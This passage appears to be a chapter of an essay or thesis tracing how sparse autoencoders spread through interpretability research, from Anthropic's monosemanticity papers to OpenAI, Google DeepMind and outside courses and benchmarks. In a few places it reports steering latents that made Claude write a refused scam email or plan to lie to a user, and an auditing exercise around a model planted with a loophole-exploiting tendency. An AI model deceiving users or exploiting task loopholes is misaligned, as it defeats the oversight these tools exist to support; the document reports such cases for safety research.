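The sparsity penalty makes the four directions worse than the correct ones. For the second or third feature, the four directions need latent values that add up to 1.37, while the correct directions need only 1. With λ = 0.2, the extra penalty averages about 0.05 per non-empty input. The correct directions make errors when features collide, but collisions are so rare that these errors add only about 0.0025.

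### Why the latents come out too small

The penalty also has a side effect. Keep the directions fixed, turn on only the first feature, and let z be the value of the first latent. The SAE rebuilds (1, 0) as (z, 0), so the loss is

(1 − z)² + λz

The slope of this loss is −2(1 − z) + λ, which equals zero at

z = 1 − λ/2

With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at a value of 0.9, where it is 0.19, compared with 0.2 at the exact answer of 1. The SAE identifies the right feature but underestimates its value by 10%. Researchers call this shrinkage.

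For a feature of strength a, the same calculation gives a − λ/2. At λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 0.3 loses a third of its value, and one of strength 0.1 or less disappears. A smaller λ reduces the shrinkage but weakens the penalty that ruled out the four directions. An SAE could avoid the penalty by pairing small latent values with long decoder directions, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each direction at 1.

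### The first demonstration, on 512 neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* came out in October 2023. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP because it was in some sense the simplest language model they profoundly didn't understand. They trained it on 100 billion tokens and then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activations. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and the paper focuses on one with 4,096.

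Some latents stopped activating during training. At four points, the team reset these "dead" latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. In the finished dictionary, 168 latents were still dead and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The team excluded both groups from its later analyses.

The researchers examined a few of the remaining latents in detail. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is highly active. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value made the model write Arabic after a list of numbers. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone studying neurons would not have noticed the feature. An SAE found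 a very similar latent in a second model trained from a different random start. The researchers acknowledge that they picked these latents because they were easy to test.

To find out whether typical latents were also interpretable, co-author Adam Jermyn scored a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He read examples from across each one's whole range of activity, because polysemantic neurons often seem to have a single meaning in their strongest examples. He gave each a score out of 14, based on how specific the explanation was and how well it fitted both the inputs and the effects on the next token. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, which means he usually couldn't form a hypothesis about a neuron.

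The difference is large, but it is based on one team member's judgments of 162 latents and neurons. The team therefore also had Claude write an explanation for each latent and neuron and use it to predict which tokens that latent or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This gap between latents and neurons is smaller than in the first test. Neither test shows whether the latents are the units that the model itself uses, though the experiments on single latents show that some affect its output.

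The researchers found no single metric for judging whether an SAE was working, so they relied on several signals, including their own reading of the latents. They described their position as "wandering in the dark". To estimate how much of the MLP they had explained, they replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstructions. This preserved 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP provides, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary. They advised readers to treat these figures with caution, because each further percentage point probably requires many more latents and some of the latents were not cleanly interpretable.

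They also found that latents split as the dictionary grows. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096, there were three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encoded ordinary text. The team hadn't known to look for this last distinction, which is a good argument for a method that doesn't begin with a list of concepts. But splitting makes it hard to claim that a dictionary is complete. The team suspected that larger dictionaries show the same true features in finer detail, and acknowledged that under some theories there is no correct number of features. In that case, the complete list that Anthropic wanted for its safety argument might not exist.

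Bricken and colleagues nevertheless thought the nature of the problem had changed. They now expected much of the interpretability agenda to depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", and they pointed out that frontier labs are good at this kind of engineering. For a single MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 latents per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters. University researchers could train an SAE on a small model, but few could afford one that size.

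### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

Seven months later, the team applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is also smaller than an MLP layer, so training took less compute.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead after training | Latents still alive |
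|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

In each case, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The team planned the largest run with scaling laws, formulas fitted to many smaller runs. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. With the best split between the two, the loss fell roughly as a power of the compute used, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. These trends made it reasonable to try training a very large SAE. But the laws predict only the training loss, and the team said they didn't know whether a lower loss reflects what they care about.

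Many latents were abstract. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and also in photographs, even though the SAE was trained only on text. Another responds to errors in code, such as a misspelt variable name or a division by zero, in several programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers set this latent to a high value, the model predicted an error message for code that had no bug. When they set it to a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug.

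They steered the model with the bridge latent in the same way. When they set it to 10 times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic also made a version of the model, called Golden Gate Claude, with this latent permanently amplified. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that it brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

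The demonstration was easy for people outside the field to understand, and it proves that the direction has a powerful effect with an obvious meaning. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because 10 times the maximum is by definition higher than any value the researchers observed. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that even a carefully controlled edit can push activations outside the range a model naturally produces.

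Anthropic considered the latents connected to safety the most important. The team found latents for flattery, secrecy, scam emails, biological weapons, security holes in code and AI systems that improve themselves. Raising the scam latent made Claude write a scam email that it would otherwise refuse to write. Raising the secrecy latent made Claude plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user.

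In one case study, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer can't do this, because the word is still in the text it reads, but Claude claimed to have forgotten it. Just before Claude answered, a latent for internal conflict was active. When the team raised this latent to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget it. The team hadn't predicted that such a latent would matter.

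Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to conclude too much from this, since any model trained on stories about betrayal should have such features. What matters is when they are active. They also said the work does not show that any of these features are "actually useful for safety".

They did compare latents with simpler directions in a few cases. They computed each direction from the same few examples that had led them to the latent, subtracting the average activation for the negative examples from the average for the positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most, and in most cases steering with them failed where the latent had succeeded. This favours SAEs when only a few examples are available, but it doesn't show how an SAE compares with a probe trained on hundreds of examples. They also left open whether the advantage would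 matter in practice. Their broader argument was that training an SAE once yields millions of directions, including some that nobody would have thought to look for.

### How far the list was from complete

Claude 3 Sonnet can name every borough of London, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. To find out why, the team looked at up to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept was likely to have its own latent if it was common enough in the training text. The threshold was slightly below one occurrence per N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, the dictionary therefore starts to miss concepts that occur less than about once in 12 million tokens. The team expected to need about a billion live latents for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

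This is a problem for the team's idea of enumerative safety, which needs a complete list of features. The team thought its list was probably short by orders of magnitude, even for the one layer it had studied. Finding every feature at every layer with the existing method would take much more computing power than training Claude did, which the team called untenable. A missing latent doesn't prove that the information is missing, since several broader latents can describe a concept together, as "large city" and "New York State" do for New York City. But someone checking the list for a specific danger would then find no single latent for it.

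The authors also believed that shrinkage was significantly harming the results, regardless of dictionary size. They had tried one alternative penalty, which improved the numerical measures but made the latents harder to interpret, for reasons they didn't understand.

### OpenAI removes the penalty

In June 2024, two weeks after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI published its own large SAE. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which they took from a paper of 2013. The encoder keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero:

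z = TopK(Wₑ(h − b))

The loss is then just the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖². In the triangle example with k = 1, the reading for the first feature stays at 1 because no penalty lowers it to 0.9.

The researchers tested whether this happens in real SAEs. They took trained SAEs, kept the same latents active on each input, and adjusted the latents' values to copy the input as accurately as possible. The values tended to go up in SAEs with the penalty, as expected if they had been too small, but not in TopK SAEs. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in quality between the two kinds of SAE, so shrinkage wasn't the penalty's only disadvantage.

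TopK also has a drawback, because it uses the same number of latents for every token. In the triangle with k = 1, it can represent only one feature when two are on. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two later designs that handle this differently. One limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, and the other learns a threshold for each latent.

OpenAI trained its largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the latents were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary. Gao and colleagues achieved this by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss that trains dead latents to model the remaining error. Like Anthropic, they found smooth scaling laws. They also found that a larger language model needs a larger SAE to reach the same error.

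They were more sceptical than Anthropic about what such numbers mean. With enough latents, an SAE could copy all the activations perfectly by giving nearly every one its own latent, without revealing any structure. They therefore proposed testing the latents themselves, for example by checking whether the SAE contains latents for 61 properties that a good dictionary should capture, such as the sentiment of a review. Larger dictionaries generally did better.

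When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the measure that Bricken and colleagues had used, which compares the damage from the replacement with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The team also reported that many randomly chosen activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic.

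Both papers, written by teams at competing companies working on different models, found that SAEs could be scaled up to commercial systems and that many of the latents made sense to people. This removed a serious doubt, since before 2024 nobody knew whether the method would work on anything but small models. But both teams measured success mainly by how accurately the SAEs reproduced the model's activations and by the quality of the latents. Gao and colleagues listed practical applications, including steering and detecting unusual behaviour, as future work.

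### From latents to circuits

Finding features was meant to be the first step towards understanding a model's computations. Templeton and colleagues tried to understand how Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off the active latents one at a time and measured how much this changed Claude's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the researchers asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, which makes sense because that question doesn't involve geography.

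They called the example somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the method found only latents that described the input or the output. Even when the method works, it shows only which latents at one layer affect the answer, not how the Lakers latent leads to the California latent.

To trace that step, a researcher has to follow the computation through the MLP layers, whose neurons are non-linear and mostly polysemantic. A transcoder makes this possible because it can stand in for an MLP layer. Like an SAE, it has an encoder, a few active latents and a decoder, but it takes the layer's input and predicts its output. An early latent adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, and a later latent applies fixed weights to the stream, so (leaving aside normalisation) the dot product of that direction and those weights gives the strength of their direct connection. If a "Dallas" latent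 has a value of 2 and its connection to a "Texas" latent has a strength of 0.4, it adds 0.8 to the input that determines whether "Texas" is active. Elhage and colleagues had been able to follow such paths only in models without MLPs.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues already wanted to use transcoders, but they believed that large models often spread a feature over several layers, because nothing in training keeps it in one. A transcoder for a single layer would then capture only part of the feature. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) addressed this with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

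With the transcoder, the researchers could draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. The nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the possible next tokens, and each arrow shows how much one node contributed to another. Error nodes represent what the transcoder failed to predict. The researchers keep the attention patterns from the original run, so the effects between latents are linear and can be added up. They then remove the nodes and arrows that hardly affect the answer and group latents with similar meanings by hand.

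Anthropic published the method in March 2025 together with *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Amodei's essay retells one of their examples, a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas:

1. The word "Dallas" activates latents for Dallas, and the word "capital" activates latents for capitals.
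2. The Dallas latents activate latents for Texas, a word that isn't in the question.
3. The Texas latents and the capital latents together activate latents that make the model answer "Austin".

The graph also contained a weaker shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. To test the main path, the researchers replaced the Texas latents in the model's activations with latents for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't do this, so the experiment is good evidence that the model uses the middle step. Other graphs showed Claude choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, and using some of the same latents for a concept in different languages.

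Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they thought even these captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so it doesn't show what the model would do with another. And since the attention patterns are fixed, the original graphs can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended there. In July 2025, Anthropic's team published a way to add that explanation. It also released a toy model of "mechanistic unfaithfulness", in which a transcoder predicts the right outputs through a different computation from that of the network it is meant to explain.

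### Amodei's case and the 2027 target

Amodei published his essay the month after the circuit papers. He argued that many of the risks of AI arise because nobody can see why a model does what it does. A developer can't rule out deception by watching how a model behaves, because a deceptive model would behave well. Developers also can't list all the ways to trick a model into giving dangerous help, and can only discover them one by one. If people could look inside a model, they might be able to block whole classes of problems at once.

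He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI. It would check a new model for many problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Developers would address the problems they found with further training, then scan the model again. He expected such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to release its most capable models.

Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was also willing to bet strongly that the full MRI would exist within 5 to 10 years. But he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how they work. He saw a race between interpretability and the models' abilities, and thought each advance would help even if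 the MRI wasn't finished in time.

He was optimistic because recent progress had been fast. In about 18 months, Anthropic had gone from a one-layer model to tracing steps of reasoning in a commercial product. He also described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

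Someone who doubts SAEs can still accept the argument for urgency, but the 2027 target requires tools that work reliably, and the evidence for such tools was thin. Amodei said that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but this was the size of the largest dictionary, and about two-thirds of its latents were dead. He estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He also expected models to contain millions of circuits, and his researchers had found only a small number, by hand. Some teams in the exercise made good use of the tools, but this doesn't show that they needed them.

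Amodei encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and warned that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it if they didn't. He told academics and independent researchers that the subject suited them because it resembles basic science and much of it doesn't require huge computing resources. He thought it was an ideal time to join the field because the results on circuits had opened up so many directions.

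## How outside researchers took up the programme

Many academics and independent researchers were already working in the field when Amodei invited them to join it in April 2025. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda that July, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Most newcomers couldn't learn the work from colleagues in the same office, as Anthropic's staff could, so they depended on free software, lists of open problems, courses and mentors. Nanda contributed to nearly all of these.

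### Tools and problems from a former Anthropic researcher

Nanda worked with Olah at Anthropic and then left to do independent research. When the podcast AXRP (2023) released an interview with him in February 2023, he was writing material for newcomers and about to join DeepMind's interpretability team.

Anthropic's researchers examined models with Garcon, an internal tool that Nelson Elhage and Olah had built. After leaving Anthropic, Nanda found plenty of free software for running and training language models but very little for examining them, so he wrote a library called TransformerLens. On its PyPI page, he credits Garcon as the inspiration for its core features. TransformerLens loads an open model such as GPT-2, saves any activation the researcher asks for, and lets the researcher change or remove activations while the model runs. With it, a student using a free online notebook could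 repeat Anthropic's experiments on induction heads.

*TransformerLens* began on 26 August 2022. By May 2024, it had 954 stars (bookmarks by other programmers) and 216 copies that people had made for their own changes, according to ecosyste.ms. Joseph Bloom, whom PyPI lists as a later maintainer, took over its upkeep, followed by Bryce Meyer.

Around the end of 2022 Nanda also published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts for people new to the field. He sorted the problems into nine areas and graded them from A to D. A beginner might finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, while a D problem was an ambitious idea that would need serious planning. Jay Bailey, a trainee of Nanda's, turned the list into a spreadsheet where people could sign up for a problem and find collaborators.

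Several of the problems came directly from Anthropic's papers. *Toy Models*, for example, predicted that important features get their own dimension, and Nanda suggested checking whether a word's position in the text has its own dimension in GPT-2. But he also included problems about networks trained to add numbers and small game-playing agents that pursue the wrong goal, as well as follow-ups to a study by Redwood Research. So someone who worked through the list wouldn't necessarily have ended up studying superposition.

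In July 2024 Nanda added a note that he no longer recommended the list, by then about a year and a half old, partly because it left out sparse autoencoders. The same month, the interpretability team at Apollo Research, a small AI safety organisation in London, published more than 45 project ideas of its own as an update. The first group was on sparse dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders, with suggestions for better transcoders, faster training and toy models of how latents split. Apollo's list is not a neutral measure of the field's interests, though, because the team included Lee Sharkey, who had helped to introduce the method.

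### Courses and mentoring

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London course in the programming skills that AI safety research requires. Its first run had five full-time participants. The fourth, in September and October 2024, took 33 people from about 350 applicants. ARENA devoted one of the three compulsory topic weeks to transformers and mechanistic interpretability. Participants learned TransformerLens and studied induction heads, superposition, SAEs, linear probes and the Redwood study. They estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 3.7 weeks.

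After ARENA's second run, in mid-2023, its organisers thought that mechanistic interpretability had taken up too much of the course. Their report gave good practical reasons for the imbalance: experiments give quick feedback and need little computing power or prior knowledge, and there are many open problems. They also thought the topic was popular with new researchers partly because programmes like theirs had produced so much teaching material on it. If so, some people chose the field because it was the easiest to enter, and their choice is weak evidence about whether its methods work.

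MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for about ten weeks. In summer 2023, by MATS's count, a fifth of the final projects involved mechanistic interpretability. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that it featured in 37% of scholars' talks in the next round, from January to March 2024. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* between the two rounds, which may have contributed to the increase, but a few changes among the mentors could account for much of it. MATS chooses its mentors first and then lets them pick scholars, and Nanda alone supervised 10 of the 63 in the winter round.

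Nanda's group is the clearest example of how lab papers reached newcomers. Applicants spent about ten hours on a small open problem and sent him their progress. He admitted 30 of them to a month of remote training, in which they watched him do research, worked in pairs and discussed four papers. Three were from Anthropic (*A Mathematical Framework*, *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*), and the fourth was the Redwood study. The trainees also debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all.

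Rocket and colleagues knew that MATS could steer AI safety research by accident, because it had about 60 scholars in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers. They decided to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability. For summer 2024, the organisers planned to reduce interpretability work as a whole from 44% of scholars' research to 35%. Interpretability would still be the largest track, and it was what most applicants and potential mentors wanted to work on.

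The prospect of a job gave newcomers another reason to learn what the labs were working on. Among 23 MATS scholars who said which organisations they would like to meet at a career fair, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were the most popular choices. Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic contacted ARENA immediately after its second run to ask about promising participants.

By late 2024 sparse autoencoders had also reached academic workshops. That November, BlackboxNLP, where language processing researchers have discussed how neural networks work internally since 2018, published a Google DeepMind paper on them. The following month Nanda (2024) gave an invited talk, *Sparse Autoencoders*, at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. He called them a big focus of recent work and went through their biggest problems. In an earlier talk for the non-profit FAR.AI, *Mechanistic Interpretability*,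 he had presented them as his team's main focus and a tool for resolving superposition.

### Sharing the cost of sparse autoencoders

Nanda had told newcomers that they could do useful work on a small model in an online notebook. This was true for research on induction heads, but training a good set of SAEs for a modern model costs far more, and someone has to pay for that before researchers can study the latents.

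One person could train SAEs for GPT-2. In February 2024 Bloom released SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of the model's smallest version, and then developed SAELens, a library for training SAEs and loading ones that others have trained. tegridy's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an online tutorial, uses a few lines of code to load one of Bloom's SAEs, which has 24,576 latents for an activation of 768 numbers, or 32 per number. Johnny Lin's website Neuronpedia lets people look up latents without writing code. Each latent has its own page showing the texts that activate it most, so people can argue about what it means. MATS scholars organised their own event around Neuronpedia in the winter of 2023–24.

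Most outside researchers lacked the resources to train SAEs on larger models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that they were releasing Google DeepMind's SAEs because the high cost of training a comprehensive set was limiting research outside industry. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained very large SAEs, but each had done so only at a single layer of a proprietary model that outsiders couldn't run.

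Gemma Scope covers two open models, Gemma 2 2B with 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B with 42. The team trained SAEs in two sizes at three places in every layer (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), for a total of 408. It also trained larger SAEs at some layers, with up to about a million latents each, and a few SAEs for the 27B model. The full release contains more than 2,000 SAEs because the team trained most of them at several levels of sparsity. The main set has over 30 million latents, though many probably overlap.

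Training used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations took up over 20 million gigabytes. A university group was unlikely to be able to repeat this. The team covered every layer because researchers need latents at each step of the computation to trace a circuit. It released everything under a licence that allows almost any use.

Outside researchers gained a great deal from Google DeepMind's release of SAEs for Gemma 2, which let them start studying the model with SAEs immediately. But they also inherited the lab's choices of model, training text and SAE design, and anyone who preferred a different way of dividing up the network would have had to build it first.

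### The contest to rebuild activations with fewer latents

Google DeepMind took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from another lab. In a progress update from spring 2024, its team named scaling SAEs and studying their basic science as its two main goals. The team modelled the update on Anthropic's monthly bulletins and, like Anthropic, compared its contents to remarks at a lab meeting. The team also tested Anthropic's advice before using it. A new technique for reviving dead latents did worse than the older method of resetting them, until the team modified the new technique. The team adopted only one of the training improvements that Anthropic had suggested that February.

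Much of the work that followed competed on sparsity and reconstruction. Sparsity is the average number of latents active per token. Researchers often measure reconstruction by how much it worsens the language model's predictions. Because improving one measure worsens the other, they train several versions of a design and plot the results as a curve. A new design is better if it worsens predictions less with the same number of active latents. These measures are popular partly because a computer can calculate both overnight without anyone having to read the latents.

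The original SAE design could be improved because it made latent values too small, a problem called shrinkage. The sparsity penalty and the ReLU both contribute to it. Suppose a latent has a value of 1 when its feature is on and 0.2 when an unrelated feature overlaps with it. The SAE needs an offset of −0.2 for the ReLU to set the false value to zero, but this offset also reduces the correct value to 0.8.

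Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Gated SAEs in April 2024. These split the encoder in two. One part decides which latents are active and the other sets their values, so the penalty can act on the decision without shrinking the result. In July the same group published a simpler design, JumpReLU, which it then used for Gemma Scope. Each latent learns its own threshold θ, and a reading r becomes

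JumpReLU(r) = r if r > θ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 0.3, the false reading of 0.2 becomes 0 and the correct reading stays at 1. The loss also changes, to

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

An active latent now adds the same penalty whether its value is 1 or 10, so the penalty doesn't push the values down. But the number of active latents changes in jumps. A tiny change to a threshold usually leaves that number the same, so the training algorithm can't determine which way to move the threshold. The team had to use an approximation based on the readings close to each threshold.

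Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, who were close to the labs but not on their staff, developed BatchTopK in Nanda's MATS group in summer 2024. AI Forensics' *Sparsity* page lists it as a poster at that year's NeurIPS. Unlike OpenAI's TopK, BatchTopK sets one limit on active latents for a whole batch of tokens. With 4,096 tokens and an average of 50 latents each, it keeps the 204,800 highest latent values across the batch, so a technical term might get 80 latents and a comma 20. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that it reconstructs model activations better than TopK but had mixed results against JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B.

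Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem. An SAE might have one latent for words that begin with L and another for "lion". If the "lion" latent also writes the direction for "begins with L", the general latent can stay off whenever the word is "lion", and the SAE saves one active latent. Researchers call this absorption. It improves sparsity, but it leaves a latent that seems to mean "begins with L" and has unpredictable exceptions. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and trains several nested dictionaries at once:

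L = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and a rule such as BatchTopK keeps the latents sparse. If the general latent is among the first thousand and the "lion" latent isn't, the smallest dictionary has to represent "lion" without the "lion" latent, so training encourages the general latent to be active. Bussmann and the independent researcher Noa Nabeshima each worked on versions of this idea in late 2024 and published a joint paper with Adam Karvonen and Nanda in 2025.

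Nanda co-authored the papers on all four designs. Outsiders made real contributions to the contest, but its main organiser had learned the field at Anthropic and by then led a team at Google DeepMind.

The contest also lacked an agreed, reliable measure of an SAE's quality, as Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged in Gemma Scope. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment with 128 known features that shows why how well an SAE rebuilds activations is a poor substitute. Letting more latents be active normally makes an activation easier to rebuild, but raising the number from 20 to 50 in a TopK SAE cut the share of true features it recovered from 98.4% to 23.4%.

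### SAEBench widens the test

In July 2024 Apollo Research asked for a central place for public benchmarks, where anyone could upload an SAE and have it scored, and suggested Neuronpedia as the host. Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues largely met the request with SAEBench, releasing a first version that December and a paper in March 2025. Bloom and Lin were co-authors, and Neuronpedia displays the results.

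SAEBench has eight measures. It keeps the effect on the model's predictions and adds tests of how useful the latents are. One tests whether a few latents are enough to identify a concept, such as the language of a text. Another counts cases of absorption. A third measures whether suppressing the relevant latents removes a model's dangerous knowledge of biology while leaving its other knowledge intact. The team also trained and released more than 200 SAEs of different designs so that others could compare them under equal conditions.

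Better scores on the old metrics did not reliably bring better scores on the new ones. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction but much better at separating concepts, and their advantage grew with dictionary size. A researcher who judged SAEs only by that trade-off would have rejected one of the better designs. But SAEBench was still mainly meant to rank SAEs against each other, so it was less useful for deciding whether to use one at all.

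### What did not start at Anthropic

Researchers applied sparse coding to language before Anthropic was founded. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite as a precedent the interpretable sparse sentence embeddings that Trifonov and colleagues built in 2018. In March 2021, nine months before Anthropic opened its research site, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to the activations of Google's language model BERT. They found directions for particular senses of a word and for patterns across a sentence. Olshausen had helped develop sparse coding in the 1990s to explain how the brain represents images.

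The 2021 paper had the main elements of the later programme, but no comparable wave of research followed it. This suggests that Anthropic's papers helped create interest in the idea, rather than just appearing when researchers were ready to take it up. The comparison is imperfect, though, because ChatGPT came out in between and brought far more people, money and open models into the study of language models.

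Two groups of outside researchers took up a problem Anthropic had posed and published a working method before Anthropic did. Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, published an interim report on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in December 2022, three months after *Toy Models* and ten months before Anthropic published its own SAE results. They showed that an SAE could recover known features from artificial data, and began to try it on a small language model. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues followed in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic, with SAEs for the open Pythia models.

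Redwood Research took a different approach. In November 2022 Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues published a study of how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which works roughly as follows:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Other heads pass this on to the end of the sentence, where it stops later heads from attending to "John".
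3. A last group of heads attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it.

When the researchers removed heads from the last group, backup heads took over, so deleting a component can make it seem less important than it is. They used Anthropic's account of attention heads but didn't need SAEs or a solution to superposition, because they started from one behaviour and worked backwards. The study became a standard exercise. ARENA taught it, Nanda's trainees read it, and Huben and colleagues used its task to test their SAEs.

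University researchers had methods of their own. David Bau's group developed some of the early work on activation patching. Nanda gave Wiblin an example in which researchers ask a model which sport Babe Ruth played, but replace the activations in one part of the network with those from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the relevant fact. In 2022 the group used such experiments to edit a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then gave directions to Rome. Nanda admires the work but thinks the edit drowned out the old fact without removing it. An edited model can say that Barack Obama was born in Rome if the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower.

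Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford published a more formal approach, causal abstraction, in June 2021. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be using and says where in the network each intermediate result should be. For example, a network that adds three numbers might first add two of them. The researcher gives it 1 + 2 + 3, but replaces the activations that supposedly hold the first sum with those from 4 + 5 + 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 9 + 3, or 12. This test is demanding, but unlike an SAE, it needs a hypothesis to start from.

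Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear probes on the layers of image classifiers in 2016, and by 2022 probing was a standard method in language processing. Lieberum and colleagues contrast SAEs with probes and steering, which require much less compute. Researchers who took up SAEs in 2023 therefore had well-known alternatives.

### How strong the signs of influence are

The evidence of Anthropic's influence is strongest for code and teaching. TransformerLens took its core features from an Anthropic tool, three of the four papers in Nanda's training were Anthropic's, and the ARENA curriculum covered the same topics. Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, brought most of this to outsiders on his own initiative, so the company's ideas spread widely without it having to organise the effort. The largest public set of SAEs, however, came from Google DeepMind.

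Anthropic's statement of the problem also clearly influenced some outside researchers. The title of the Conjecture report described taking features "out of superposition", using the term from *Toy Models*, and Nanda's list had a separate area for superposition. This influence is much harder to find in the university work on causal abstraction, probing and model editing, which had begun earlier and could continue whether or not anyone solved superposition.

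The evidence is mixed on how much Anthropic's example led others to adopt sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Outside researchers had published SAEs for language models first, but Anthropic probably did a lot to make them popular. After October 2023 they became central to Google DeepMind's work and Apollo's project list, even though some alternatives needed less compute and nobody had shown that SAEs were better at practical tasks. This is what one would expect if Anthropic's example mattered, and critics now argue that it mattered too much. However, the early results were also impressive enough to attract researchers on their merits.

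Shared measures of success are fairly weak evidence that outside researchers were following Anthropic. Nearly everyone competing to design better sparse autoencoders reported sparsity and reconstruction, as Anthropic had, but sparse coding has always involved a trade-off between the two, so outsiders would probably have reported both anyway. Anthropic more plausibly influenced the habit of judging latents by whether a person can name them, though Huben and colleagues scored their latents for interpretability at about the same time. When the usual measures proved too narrow, a group made up mostly of outsiders built SAEBench.

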